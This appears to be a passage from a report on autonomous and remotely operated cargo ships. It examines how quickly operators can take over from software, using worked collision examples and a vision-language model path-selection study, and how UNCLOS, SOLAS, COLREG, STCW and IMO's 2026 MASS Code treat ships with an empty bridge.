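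These results weaken the case for keeping somebody on the bridge merely to watch a screen. But they don't make an empty bridge safe, because it relies on alarms even more, and most participants failed to act on this one. Other alarms had been sounding every five minutes to make the exercise realistic. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *When technology takes the night watch* describes a real ship where an alarm also sounded every five minutes, and the first officer had to leave the lookout position to silence it. In time he stopped checking what it meant. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) reports that an NTNU study of 1,009 captains and mates found worries about relying too heavily on alarms and losing skills.

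The ferry, thesis, remote monitoring, empty bridge and compass experiments tested a total of 119 people, while the largest review of driving experiments covered 4,556. Half of the 119 were keeping an ordinary watch on a bridge. Nobody appears to have timed an officer woken from sleep, or an operator several hours into a quiet night shift.

### SINTEF's response-time criterion

The condition T_DL > T_MR, under which the automation's deadline must be longer than the operator's maximum response time, does not depend on one universal takeover time. Researchers at SINTEF developed it as a basis for approving ships. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, divide both times into four degrees:

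| Automation | Deadline (T_DL) | Human control | Response time (T_MR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Zero | Continuous | About zero |
| Partial | Above zero, but the system cannot calculate it | Discontinuous: awake but busy | About 1 minute or more |
| Constrained | Long enough, and the system can calculate it | Available: perhaps asleep | About 20 minutes or more |
| Full | Unlimited | None | Unlimited |

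A ship can combine levels from different rows. It might run constrained automation with a sleeping crew on a calm night at sea, then low automation with continuous control in port.

The difference between partial and constrained automation matters most. With partial automation, such as an ordinary autopilot, the officer has to judge how long she can step away, so she remains in charge. Only constrained automation can be relied on to alert her in time to take over.

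An authority that has to approve a ship can use the criterion by asking the designer to demonstrate both times. But both times are hard to establish, and a maximum response time is hard to guarantee for any person. One master in the Gdynia survey reported needing 30 minutes for a routine call, longer than the 20 minutes suggested for a sleeping crew, and an officer who is ill may never respond. In practice, a designer would have to choose a response time that nearly everyone can meet and provide a fallback for the rest.

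The deadline is hard to predict in traffic because it depends on what other ships do. Software can predict the weather, the coastline and its own ship's movements fairly well, but Rødseth and colleagues themselves write that it is generally impossible to know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. A sudden failure can also leave no time to take over, as the loss of all power did on the Viking Sky. The criterion therefore works best on open sea with few ships nearby, which is also where a late takeover does the least harm.

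### Two ships meeting head-on

Suppose an automated cargo ship meets another ship head-on at night, each making 12 knots. They close at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. The software cannot settle on a manoeuvre and triggers an alert when they are 3 miles apart, 7.5 minutes before they would meet. If the automated ship must begin to turn while they are still 1.5 miles apart, the time budget is

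(3 − 1.5) ÷ 24 hours = 3 minutes 45 seconds.

Many ships could turn later and still miss each other, but that would leave no room for a mistake by the other ship. The times below are assumptions, in minutes and seconds.

| Step | Attentive remote operator | Remote operator busy with another ship | Officer asleep on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert and stop what they were doing | 0:05 | 0:45 | 1:00 |
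| Bring up the right ship, or walk to the bridge | 0:10 | 0:30 | 3:00 |
| Understand the traffic | 0:45 | 1:15 | 2:00 |
| Choose a manoeuvre and order it | 0:30 | 0:30 | 0:30 |
| Total | 1:30 | 3:00 | 6:30 |
| Left from 3:45 | 2:15 | 0:45 | −2:45 |

The attentive operator is ready to act after one minute, then needs another half minute to choose and order a turn. One minute is roughly the upper end of what Rødseth and Wennersberg consider very likely for a shore centre. The sleeping officer needs six minutes before he can decide anything, which is close to what the masters in the Gdynia survey reported for a routine call and about twice what they reported for an emergency.

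The attentive operator has time to check her decision. The busy one succeeds with 45 seconds left if she can stop attending to the other ship at once. If that ship is also close to danger, she cannot, and she loses those 45 seconds. By the time the sleeping officer orders a turn, the ships are 0.4 miles apart and one minute from meeting.

A faster officer might just act in time. If he were ready in the masters' emergency average of 2.9 minutes and ordered the turn half a minute later, he would have about 20 seconds left. An officer who needed five minutes, as nine of the masters said they did, would be too late. Under SINTEF's criterion, the software should therefore not be in control here if the only crew it can call on are asleep. If it can call on the busy operator, it could be in control only if three minutes is her maximum rather than a typical time.

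### A small boat half a mile ahead

Now suppose the same ship is heading for a small, stationary, unlit boat. The boat gives a weak radar echo, and the sensors first detect it at half a mile. At 12 knots, the ship will reach it in 2.5 minutes.

With the same response times, the attentive operator orders a turn after 1 minute 30 seconds, when the boat is 0.2 miles (370 metres) ahead. The busy operator orders it half a minute after the ship has reached the boat, and the sleeping officer orders it four minutes after.

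Even the attentive operator may be too late, because a ship doesn't change direction at once. If the ship needs a quarter of a mile to swing clear, the time budget is only 1 minute 15 seconds, and she misses it by 15 seconds. She might act faster than the table assumes, since a single motionless boat is easier to assess than a moving ship, and drivers respond faster when they have less time. But drivers under pressure also steer more roughly and check less. Nobody has measured the few seconds' difference that determines whether the people in the boat survive.

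### Earlier alerts

In the head-on meeting, the obvious remedy is to call sooner. The necessary distance is

alert distance = distance at which action must start + closing speed × response time.

For the sleeping officer, that is 1.5 + 0.4 × 6.5, or 4.1 miles. With the 20 minutes that SINTEF's researchers suggest for a sleeping crew, it is 9.5 miles. A good radar can detect a large ship that far away in open sea. But at that distance, most ships on a collision course still have ample time to turn and usually will. An officer woken for each of them would soon get very little sleep and might start to ignore the alarm.

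Earlier alerts don't help with the small boat, because the system can't warn of something it hasn't detected. The ship needs better sensors or a lower speed. At 6 knots, the ship takes five minutes to cover the half mile. If it still needed a quarter of a mile to turn, the time budget would double to 2 minutes 30 seconds. The attentive operator would then succeed with a minute to spare, but the busy one would still be half a minute late. Slowing down wherever small boats are likely lengthens the passage but needs no new technology.

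### Better displays

Displays can shorten the time an operator needs to work out what is happening. The ferry experiment is the best evidence that this matters, because volunteers without decision support did worse. Jooyoung Park, a doctoral researcher at the Shore Control Lab, wants interfaces to give the operator a "situation at a glance", according to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*. The same article warns that an emergency override gives only the appearance of control if the operator lacks the information to use it.

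Christensen and colleagues watched operators take over a small vessel in five trial sessions and asked what they needed. The operators disliked switching their attention between a map and a camera view, and wanted the hazard, its distance and the recommended path drawn on the camera image. They preferred a few words of text to a paragraph. Under time pressure, they also needed a constant, explicit sign of which mode the vessel was in and who had control. The Manawanui's officers lacked such a sign. The study suggests improvements, but five sessions with a single scenario are too few to measure how many seconds they save.

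A better display could also save only a limited amount of time. If it halved the time needed to understand the traffic, the busy operator in the head-on example would gain about 37 seconds and the sleeping officer a minute. The officer would still be 1 minute 45 seconds too late, because he spends most of his time waking up and walking.

### Automatic manoeuvres that buy time

The ship can also gain time by slowing down while it waits for a person. If the automated ship in the head-on example could drop to 6 knots as soon as the alert sounded, the ships would close at 18 knots and the time budget would grow from 3 minutes 45 seconds to 5 minutes. If it could stop instantly, the budget would be 7 minutes 30 seconds, enough even for the sleeping officer. Real ships lose speed slowly, so the gain would be smaller. Slowing down can also be the wrong choice. When another vessel has to give way,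 the collision rules normally require a ship to keep its course and speed, and an unexpected change could confuse the other crew.

Choosing a cautious manoeuvre sometimes requires understanding what an object means. Conventional collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds, and may treat a buoy with a diver's flag like any other obstacle. Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together, could do better. Their system draws numbered paths on the vessel's camera image and keeps only those that stay on water. The model selects one of these paths or the option to hold position. The vessel then carries out the choice slowly, and the operator can override it at any time with a joystick.

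The researchers first tested the models on 40 harbour scenes containing fires, diver's flags, people in the water or unusual signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. Most of them accepted the best model's choice in 68% of scenes, compared with 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard and 45% for always holding position. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap, so the model's advantage is likely but not certain.

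The model that made the best choices took about 16 seconds to answer. The leading models took from about 6 to 59 seconds, and the slowest described the scenes only slightly better than the fastest. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 100 metres in 16 seconds, so it should probably start slowing down before the model answers. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate. The typical error of the 2025 models is still worrying, because they missed small and distant things, such as a diver's flag or a person in the water, far more often than fires. The small boat at half a mile is the same kind of hazard.

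In simulated runs on the ten fire scenes, the vessel moved at 1 knot for up to a minute. The chosen path took it an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while holding course took it 4.3 metres closer. The team then tried the whole sequence on the water five times, with a diver's flag as the hazard. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, the vessel followed it, and an operator took over and brought the vessel to the dock. These runs show that the parts work together, but they did not test whether the system would notice the flag by itself, because the researchers triggered the alerts by hand.

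Of these remedies, only automatic manoeuvres could help a sleeping officer much without waking him for every distant ship. With them, an operator who arrives after four minutes finds a ship that has already slowed or turned, and she has to understand that manoeuvre as well as the traffic before she can safely change it. The longer the software can keep the ship safe on its own, the less her response time matters and the more an authority has to rely on evidence about the software.

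## Whether the shipping treaties allow an empty bridge

Four treaties regulate who is in charge of a ship and how they keep watch, so takeover times matter in law as well as in engineering. UNCLOS, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, divides powers and duties between flag states and the states whose waters a ship uses. SOLAS covers ship safety, COLREG contains the rules for avoiding collisions, and STCW covers seafarers' training and watchkeeping. None expressly bans a ship with nobody on board, but their drafters assumed there would be a crew.

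Suppose a cargo ship of 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) sails from its flag state to a foreign port with nobody on board. Software steers it, and a remote operations centre in the flag state receives its radar picture, camera images and position. The owner could staff the centre with a continuous remote watch, in which a qualified officer sits at this ship's console for the whole voyage and has no other work. The owner could instead have an operator on call, who may be busy or asleep when an alarm sounds, while the software keeps watch. The ship could also be fully autonomous, with nobody on call.

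### Presence, equivalence and discretion

Read literally, words such as "crew" and "bridge" require people on the ship. Jungblut (2020), in *The First Step in Regulating Autonomous Ships*, takes the strictest view, that operating an autonomous ship is unlawful under existing international law. She notes that developers have therefore held most trials in confined national waters. That practice fits her view but doesn't prove it, since SOLAS lets a state decide how far the navigation rules apply to ships that stay in its internal waters.

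Supporters of functional equivalence ask instead whether someone or something fulfils the purpose of a rule. Jokiranta (2019), in *The Shipmaster in Remote & Autonomous Operations*, concludes that the chief operator of a shore centre can reasonably hold the legal status of a shipmaster under both international and Finnish law. The remaining difficulties, in his view, are the absence of people on board and the requirement of good seamanship. He advises companies to maintain enough supervision while the ship navigates itself. Kongsberg Maritime, which develops such systems, co-supervised his thesis.

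A third group argues that a ship with no crew aboard is lawful if the flag state has properly approved it, because the treaties leave crew numbers largely to the discretion of that state's authorities and let them grant exemptions. Carey (2017), in *All Hands off Deck?*, emphasizes this discretion but also expects serious legal obstacles.

IMO reviewed its treaties in a scoping exercise that ended in 2021, but did not choose between these readings. Its Maritime Safety Committee concluded that COLREG needed amending for fully autonomous ships. Margat and Stadermann's *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels* gives the committee's reasons as terminology, the rules on lights, shapes and sound signals, the role of the master, the responsibility of the remote operator, and distress signals. The committee's conclusion is evidence against the view that the present wording comfortably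 covers full autonomy. It is weaker evidence about a ship with an officer at a console ashore, and lawmakers sometimes amend a text only to remove doubt.

### A master, officers and enough crew

Article 94 of UNCLOS requires every state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over ships flying its flag. Under the article, as quoted in IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024), each ship must be "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications", and its crew must be "appropriate in qualification and numbers" for its type, size, machinery and equipment.

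A literal reader will say that "numbers" means at least one. A functional reader will reply that the master and officers can be in charge from elsewhere, since the same paragraph requires each ship to have charts and navigational instruments "on board" but does not use those words for the master and officers. This argument is reasonable but not strong, because in 1982 nobody drafting the article needed to specify where a master would be.

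Article 94 of UNCLOS refers to a ship's machinery and equipment, which supports the argument for flag state discretion because better equipment can justify a smaller crew. But the article also obliges flag states to conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices, so they can't rely on UNCLOS alone and ignore the more detailed treaties.

IMO's *Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) Convention* also sets no minimum crew size. Regulation 14 of chapter V requires all ships to be "sufficiently and efficiently manned". The flag state issues a minimum safe manning document, or an equivalent, as evidence of the crew it considers necessary. Carey contrasts Singapore, whose regulations set minimum numbers for each type of vessel, with Britain, where the owner proposes a number to the government and could propose zero.

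She supports that possibility with *Hong Kong Fir*, an English contract case from 1962. One judge suggested that a competent crew might have made the ship seaworthy even though it was short of people. If competence matters more than numbers, she argues, competent operators ashore could in theory reduce the safe number on board to zero. The case is weak support for this, since the ship had a crew and the dispute was about a contract, not a treaty. Under British guidance, *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025), a ship is safely manned if its crew includes enough competent and certified officers and ratings to meet IMO's manning principles. A ship with nobody on board can therefore meet that test only if people ashore count as crew.

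### Whether the master may be ashore

After the scoping exercise, IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees set up a joint working group on questions that cut across their treaties. (The facilitation committee deals with port formalities.) At its third session, in May 2024, delegates from more than 50 states discussed the master's role. They recalled three points on which the group had agreed the year before:

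- A human master should be responsible for the ship, whatever its mode of operation or degree of autonomy.
- The master may not need to be on board, depending on the technology and on whether anyone else is.
- The master should have the means to intervene when necessary.

The group added that masters may delegate certain tasks but not their overriding authority and responsibility. One delegation disagreed about the master's location, arguing that the wording of this authority in IMO's mandatory safety management code implies a master on board. It also warned that unclear conditions for moving responsibility ashore could undermine the existing rules.

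Much of the debate concerned ships with a master ashore and crew on board. If the link failed, a qualified person on board might act as master until it returned, but some delegates thought qualifications alone would not be enough. The group left this problem to the Maritime Safety Committee. The ship in the example has nobody on board, so it avoids the confusion over command but has no one to take over if the link fails.

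Delegates also worried that a shore centre might change masters with every watch. On a conventional ship, one master stays in command around the clock and sleeps while officers keep watch. Frequent changes would make it harder to say who held overriding authority when something went wrong, although the group noted that ferries already change masters frequently.

These agreements are good evidence of the way many governments are willing to read the treaties. However, they are not a binding interpretation, and they concern the master, who has never been required to be on the bridge at all times. Whether the officer keeping the watch may also be ashore is a separate question. IMO's MASS Code has since introduced its own provisions on shore centres, but the Code is non-mandatory, so it does not change the treaty wording.

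### Rescue

Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges flag states to require the masters of their ships to help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost. Masters must also go as fast as possible to people in distress once they know of them and, after a collision, help the other ship and the people on it. An uncrewed ship can report a liferaft, steer towards it and stay close, but it can't launch a boat or pull an exhausted swimmer out of the water.

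The article requires masters to go to people in distress only "insofar as such action may reasonably be expected". On a functional reading, one can argue that nobody reasonably expects a ship with no one aboard to do what a crew would do. The opposing argument is that an owner should not be able to reduce the duty by removing the people who would carry it out. That objection is weighty in mid-ocean, where the next ship may be many hours away.

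Masters may also decline to help if doing so would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. This excuse is weaker for an empty ship, because only the ship itself is at risk. A remote master might have to send it into seas that a crewed ship could properly avoid.

SOLAS also imposes duties that assume someone is on board. *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* explains that masters must treat rescued people humanely on board and deliver them to a place of safety, but the ships Carey describes have no accommodation. A master who decides not to respond to a distress call must record the reasons in the log and, if he has already replied, tell the rescue service that he is not coming. A remote master could do both, but a fully autonomous ship has no master to take the call.

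### Manual steering at once

Regulation 24 of SOLAS chapter V is the closest the treaties come to a rule on takeover time. When a ship is steering by autopilot in heavy traffic, poor visibility or any other hazardous navigational situation, it must be possible "to establish manual control of the ship's steering immediately". In these situations, the officer of the watch must also have a qualified helmsperson available without delay and ready at all times to take over. A responsible officer must make or supervise the switch between automatic and manual steering.

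An officer at a dedicated console can meet much of the regulation. If the rudder moves two seconds after she moves a lever, most people would probably call that immediate. But manual control is impossible if the link is down. She may also need a helmsperson with her, since the regulation refers to both an officer and a helmsperson, and under British guidance ships should staff their watches so that a helmsperson is available. A flag state that accepts one person at the console is therefore relaxing the rule.

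An operator on call cannot comply with the regulation in hazardous conditions. In the head-on example in the previous section, even the operator who was awake but busy with another ship needed three minutes to order a turn. The regulation does not apply in clear, open water, so an on-call arrangement could be lawful there if the software always summoned the operator before the ship met traffic or fog. The software cannot do this when a hazard appears suddenly.

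Complying with the regulation may also make ships less safe. Porathe would rather have remote operators with faded skills order a heading and speed than steer by hand. This would count as control of the steering if the regulation is read functionally, but not if it is read literally, because an automatic system would still be moving the rudder.

Some duties require people on board however the ship is controlled. Crews must practise emergency steering at least every three months, including direct control from the steering gear compartment. An owner could send a team aboard in port for the drill, but nobody would be on board to do the steering in an emergency at sea.

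### Look-out and good seamanship

Rule 5 of COLREG requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times, and to use all other available means that suit the conditions. The purpose is to make "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision".

According to Margat and Stadermann, most legal writers accept that technical equipment can meet COLREG's requirement for a lookout by sight and hearing, but they disagree on whether the rule must first be amended. Zhou and colleagues think computer vision could meet the requirement only after an amendment. Stępień and Trowers think interpretation is enough, partly because COLREG never defines sight or hearing. Read literally, the rule lists other means in addition to sight and hearing, which suggests that radar can supplement eyes and ears but not replace them.

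The wording fits a continuous remote watch better than it fits software. An officer who watches camera images and listens through microphones is still using sight and hearing, only at a distance. A program that classifies objects in the same images is not using sight or hearing in any ordinary sense, however well it performs.

But the ship may not be able to send the officer detailed enough video. The classification society DNV, a private body that inspects ships and sets technical standards for them, wants images good enough for her to detect objects as well as she could from a manned bridge. Margat and Stadermann estimate that an all-round view showing objects up to 5 kilometres away needs a resolution of over 100 megapixels at 30 frames a second. Even compressed, this video would need about 150 megabits a second, which they consider more than a satellite or medium-range radio link can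 carry. DNV also thinks continuous video will be hard to sustain for a whole voyage, though it may work for docking.

The ship can send less data if software on board selects what the officer sees. She can then appraise only what the software has detected, so even a continuous remote watch depends partly on the software's look-out. That look-out is harder at night, when the software must identify ships and buoys by the colour, position and rhythm of their lights. Margat and Stadermann warn that software on a rolling ship may mistake two flashes of one buoy for two separate objects.

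Rule 2 adds the "ordinary practice of seamen", which lawyers treat as meaning good seamanship. The rule requires precautions that no other rule spells out, and allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. When fishing boats block the obvious turn, as in the opening example, rule 2 leaves the choice to judgement.

Trowers sets the standard of good seamanship at the skill and knowledge of the average good master and crew, not extraordinary ability. This helps automation, because the software doesn't have to be perfect. But engineers have no agreed definition to program. The few classification societies that mention good seamanship in their guidance on autonomous ships apply it to the remote operators. The American Bureau of Shipping, for example, expects an operator to meet requirements for good seamanship and timely response at all times. This implies that a person must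 be able to exercise judgement, which is hard to reconcile with full autonomy and difficult for an operator on call.

### The officer on the bridge

The clearest obstacle to an empty bridge is in STCW. Norway's regulation *Watchkeeping on passenger ships and cargo ships* (1999), which has the same wording as the treaty's regulation VIII/2, requires the officer who has the navigational watch to stay "physically present" throughout it, either on the bridge itself or in a "directly associated location". It gives the chartroom and the bridge control room as examples.

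It is hard to read "directly associated location" as including a remote operations centre, although a functional reading could include one because a data link connects it to the ship. Both examples are rooms from which an officer can reach the bridge in a few steps, and "physically" would mean very little if a control room hundreds of miles away qualified.

The rules for engineers further weaken the functional reading. According to *Excerpts from the 2010 STCW Code*, an engineering watch may or may not require the officer's physical presence in the machinery spaces. When those spaces are unattended, the duty engineer must be "immediately available and on call". The drafters therefore knew how to write a rule for an officer who answers an alarm from elsewhere, yet they required presence on the bridge. The treaty system can accept automation with a person on call, as the engine-room rule shows,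 but it did so through an express provision.

The better argument for empty ships is that STCW does not apply to them. Article III of IMO's *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers* (1978) says the treaty covers "seafarers serving on board sea-going ships", and an empty ship has none. Carey accepts that on its face the treaty will not apply to a ship without people. An IMO working group took a similar line in 2023 when it placed remote masters and operators outside STCW.

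This argument follows the text closely, but it oddly implies that the treaty would forbid a periodically empty bridge and not cover the more radical plan of a ship with no seafarers on board. If the owner keeps two officers on board and lets them sleep on clear nights while the software steers, the empty bridge breaches the watch rule because the officers are seafarers serving on board. If the owner sends both of them home, there is no breach.

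A literal reader can reply that regulation VIII/2 also requires a safe continuous watch on all sea-going ships at all times, and that an owner can't escape this duty by leaving nobody on board. This reply suits the treaty's purpose, which is safety at sea. But it reads article III, which defines whom the whole convention covers, more broadly than its wording supports, and neither side has a decisive answer.

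An owner who won this argument would still be regulated. Article V of STCW leaves matters that the convention does not expressly cover to national legislation, so the flag state would have to set its own standards for remote officers. UNCLOS would still require appropriate qualifications, and SOLAS sufficient manning. The owner would also be at a disadvantage because its remote officers would have no STCW certificates for other countries to recognise.

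### What a flag state can waive

Several SOLAS provisions support functional equivalence. A flag state may approve equipment with new features if its functions are at least as effective as those the relevant chapter requires. A ship of unconventional design that cannot meet the rules on the view from the bridge may use arrangements that come as close to them as is practical. Both provisions concern equipment and design, and neither allows a camera to replace an officer.

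Regulation 3 of chapter V allows a flag state to grant an individual ship exemptions or equivalents "of a partial or conditional nature" if applying the chapter in full would be "unreasonable or unnecessary". That depends on how far the ship sails from the coast, the length and type of voyage, whether the route is free of general hazards, and anything else that affects safety. The state must consider the effect on all other ships, and each year it must report new exemptions to IMO with reasons.

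These conditions suit a short, sheltered crossing on a fixed route but are poorly suited to an ocean-going fleet, because an exemption for one ship on one kind of voyage does not cover other ships or voyages, and it is doubtful whether removing the entire crew counts as "partial". Britain grants exemptions only for a set period and only if its maritime agency is satisfied that safety will not suffer. National authorities vary in how they use this power.

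The flag state decides how far many of the chapter's rules apply to ships under 150 gross tonnage on any voyage and ships under 500 on domestic voyages. These rules include the one on manual steering but not the one on manning. The provision does not cover the ship in the example, which has a gross tonnage of 5,000 and is on an international voyage.

A SOLAS exemption also cannot waive duties under other treaties, such as the look-out required by COLREG or the duty of rescue under UNCLOS. COLREG's allowance for unusual ships covers lights, shapes and sound signals, not look-out. STCW permits equivalent arrangements for education and training, including some adapted to technical developments, if they are at least as safe. Using that clause to move the watch ashore would require a broad reading of it. The discretion argument is therefore strongest on crew numbers, where the treaties leave the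 flag state room to decide, and weakest on look-out and rescue.

### How one officer relieves another

For handovers between people, the law already has a detailed standard. STCW's code sets out how one officer takes over the navigational watch from another, and national rules and training follow it. South Africa's rules under the *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) list what the relieving officer must check, and *Assessment OICNW-2-2F*, a practical test at a maritime academy, turns the standard into things that an examiner can observe. The main requirements are as follows:

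- The officer going off duty tells the master of any doubt about whether the relief is fit to take over.
- The relief learns the condition of the navigation and safety equipment, the errors of the compasses, the position and movement of nearby ships, the hazards to expect and anything that affects the depth of water under the keel.
- The officer going off duty passes on the course, speed, weather, visibility and steering mode in use, after checking the traffic both by eye and on the instruments.
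- If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the handover waits until the manoeuvre is over.
- The officer going off duty stays on the bridge until the relief says that he or she is ready.

Similarly, when the master comes to the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master specifically says he has taken over and both understand this. On the Manawanui, such a rule would have made clear which person was in charge, but not that the autopilot was steering. The rules also depend on officers reporting honestly. The Royal Majesty's second officer received a report about a buoy that his colleague had never confirmed.

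An emergency takeover from software goes against most of this standard, because a hazard triggers it, often in the middle of a manoeuvre. The software may not detect whether the operator is fit, awake or looking at the right ship. If it stops steering when the alarm sounds, it does so before anyone has accepted control. Porathe's rule that automation should never shut off while the operator is unprepared would hold designers to roughly what the law already requires of an officer handing over the watch.

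These rules probably don't bind a machine, since they apply to officers. But setting them aside creates a problem for an operator on call. If she was the officer of the watch all along, she was keeping a watch while asleep or working on another ship. If she became the officer only when she answered the alarm, no officer had the watch before that, although regulation VIII/2 requires it to be continuous. The owner can avoid this problem only by showing that software may lawfully keep a watch, or that the STCW rule does not apply at all. The problem doesn't arise with a continuous remote watch, because the officer has the watch from the start and can hand it to the next officer at the same console under the existing rules.

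### When a slow takeover becomes a breach

No treaty sets a maximum takeover time, but a slow response becomes a legal defect when the ship depends on it to satisfy a rule. Rule 5 requires a look-out that produces a full appraisal of the risk of collision, and Rule 8 requires avoiding action in ample time. Under Regulation 15 of SOLAS chapter V, bridge designers must aim for alarms that reveal errors "in time for the bridge team and the pilot to take appropriate action". If the software cannot resolve a situation and the person it calls understands the situation too late, nobody has made the Rule 5 appraisal in time.

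In the head-on example, the sleeping officer needed six and a half minutes and had less than four. If the owner knew this, had nobody else to call and still relied on the software in that situation, it would be hard to argue that the look-out was proper. It would be equally hard to argue that the ship was sufficiently manned, because the purpose of manning is to have somebody who can act.

SINTEF's technical criterion could also serve as a legal test. If the automation's deadline is longer than the operator's maximum response time, the owner can argue that the software and operator together keep a proper look-out. If it is shorter, the owner has to show that the software can manage alone. No court or treaty body appears to have adopted this test, but it would give the treaties' terms "sufficiently" and "proper" a measurable meaning, which they now lack.

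The test shouldn't be stricter for uncrewed ships than for crewed ones. In the example with the unlit boat half a mile ahead, even the attentive operator was too late, and a crew on the bridge might have been too. The average good master sometimes misses such a boat without breaking any rule. But he might have slowed down where small boats were likely. COLREG rule 6 requires a safe speed at all times, and a ship that needs longer to bring in a human decision has reason to go slower.

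Being on the bridge doesn't guarantee a good watch. Most of the seafarers in the Newcastle simulator experiment missed the drifting compass, although all of them were on the simulated bridge, as a literal reading of STCW requires. This is the best practical argument against that reading, but it supports changing the rule more than interpreting it as if it had already changed.

The table sets the three arrangements against the rules, assuming that the flag state has approved the ship and that the link works.

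| Rule | Continuous remote watch | Operator on call | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS 94: master and officers in charge | Arguable | Arguable for the master, weak for the officers | Not met if nobody is in charge |
| UNCLOS 98: rescue | Can approach and report, but not lift anyone out of the water | The same, after a delay | Depends on software recognising distress |
| SOLAS V/14: sufficient manning | Arguable | Arguable only if the operator can respond in time | Very weak |
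| SOLAS V/24: immediate manual steering | Probably met, if a helmsperson is also ready | Not met in hazardous conditions | Not met in hazardous conditions |
| COLREG 2: good seamanship | A person can exercise judgement | Only after the alarm | No person to exercise it |
| COLREG 5: look-out | Good case, if the images are good enough | Depends on software until the operator has understood | Depends entirely on software |
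| STCW VIII/2: officer on the bridge | Not met, unless STCW does not apply | The same | The same |

It is defensible to argue that a continuous remote watch complies with most of these rules, but the argument is weak on rescue and the STCW presence rule. If the link fails, the argument under the steering and look-out rules is no stronger than it is for a fully autonomous ship. The argument for an operator on call depends on evidence about two times that are both hard to establish, and full autonomy needs new law.

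### What a coastal state may refuse

Other states do not have to share the flag state's reading. Their power to act on their own depends on where the ship is.

A state has the most control over its ports and internal waters. It may set conditions for entry and turn away a foreign ship that does not meet them, so the destination in the example could refuse a ship with nobody on board. Article 211 of UNCLOS requires states to publicise any special entry conditions aimed at preventing pollution and to notify the competent international organisation. Many ports also require a pilot, a local expert who boards to guide the ship in. Carey points out that these rules differ from port to port and could keep autonomous ships out of some. Boarding an empty ship is also a problem under SOLAS, which requires a responsible officer to supervise the rigging of the pilot's ladder and arrange an escort to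 the bridge.

Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state may not impose its own rules on their design, construction, manning or equipment unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. It can't, for example, demand a crew of five simply because it prefers that number. But if it reads STCW as requiring an officer on every bridge, it can say that it is enforcing an accepted standard, and the flag state will answer that the standard does not apply. Whether the ship may pass then depends on how the treaty is interpreted. The coastal state can also require ships in its territorial sea to take part in a vessel traffic service, a shore service that monitors and informs shipping, so somebody has to answer the service's calls.

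Further out, a coastal state generally cannot refuse passage because a ship has no one aboard. If it has clear grounds to believe that the flag state is not exercising proper control, it may report the facts to the flag state under article 94, and the flag state must investigate. This process is slow, and the ship is likely to have left the area before it finishes.

STCW lets port inspectors check the certificates of seafarers serving on board and obliges them to stop the ship from sailing if uncorrected deficiencies pose a danger. On an empty ship, they find no seafarers and no certificates. China has proposed that port declarations describe how such a ship operates, its shore centre and its remote operators, and that inspectors have a way to see records held at the centre. The joint working group passed these proposals to other IMO committees. One delegation objected that a shore centre,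 unlike a ship, is not an extension of the flag state's territory. If the centre is in a third country, the flag state needs that country's cooperation to oversee the people who are supposed to take over.

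## What the 2026 MASS Code requires of a handover

IMO's MASS Code is the first set of international rules written for automated ships. It lets flag states approve a ship with its master and watch officers ashore, but leaves them to decide how long a takeover may last. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July.

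The Code is not mandatory. Its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall", so they bind an owner only if a flag state makes them a condition of approval. They supplement the treaties, so a ship approved under the Code should still comply with COLREG and the navigation rules in SOLAS. If the flag state accepts compliance with the Code in place of a SOLAS rule, it should record the exemption or equivalent on the ship's SOLAS certificates.

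The Code covers cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS applies, broadly those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, together with their remote operations centres. It applies only where the flag state considers compliance with other instruments impracticable or insufficient. The resolution invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ferries, warships or high-speed cargo craft. A ship counts as a MASS only if its autonomous or remote technology augments or replaces work that a crew on board would otherwise do, so more automation alone is not enough.

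### Approval before the voyage

Suppose the owner of the cargo ship in the previous section seeks approval under the Code. The owner first writes a concept of operations, a document that describes the ship, its systems and the part people play in running it. The document includes the operational envelope, which sets limits on area, weather, traffic and radio coverage. One limit the Code suggests is a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles. Each automated system also has its own limits, called its operational design domain, and should be able to detect whether it is within them.

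The owner must also submit a summary of which tasks people do and which software does in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. The summary should allow the flag state to evaluate the operators' expected workload and how well the systems support their thinking. Remote operators should help to validate the systems in realistic scenarios before certification, and simulations should not replace full-scale tests. A flag state could use any of these steps to demand measured takeover times, although the Code contains no instruction to do so.

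If the evidence is good enough, the flag state issues a safety certificate for the ship. The remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

### From harbour to open sea

The ship leaves harbour with a master and two deckhands, who handle the mooring lines and then leave by launch. Command passes to a master ashore. Under part II, section 14.2.1, the new master should have enough time, resources and procedural support to establish situational awareness before taking responsibility. He should also be fully familiar with the ship and any centre involved.

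This provision applies when command passes to a centre, within a centre or between two centres. It does not mention transfers from a centre to a master who boards near the destination, although that master may have seen nothing of the voyage. Only the Code's more general rules on awareness apply in that case.

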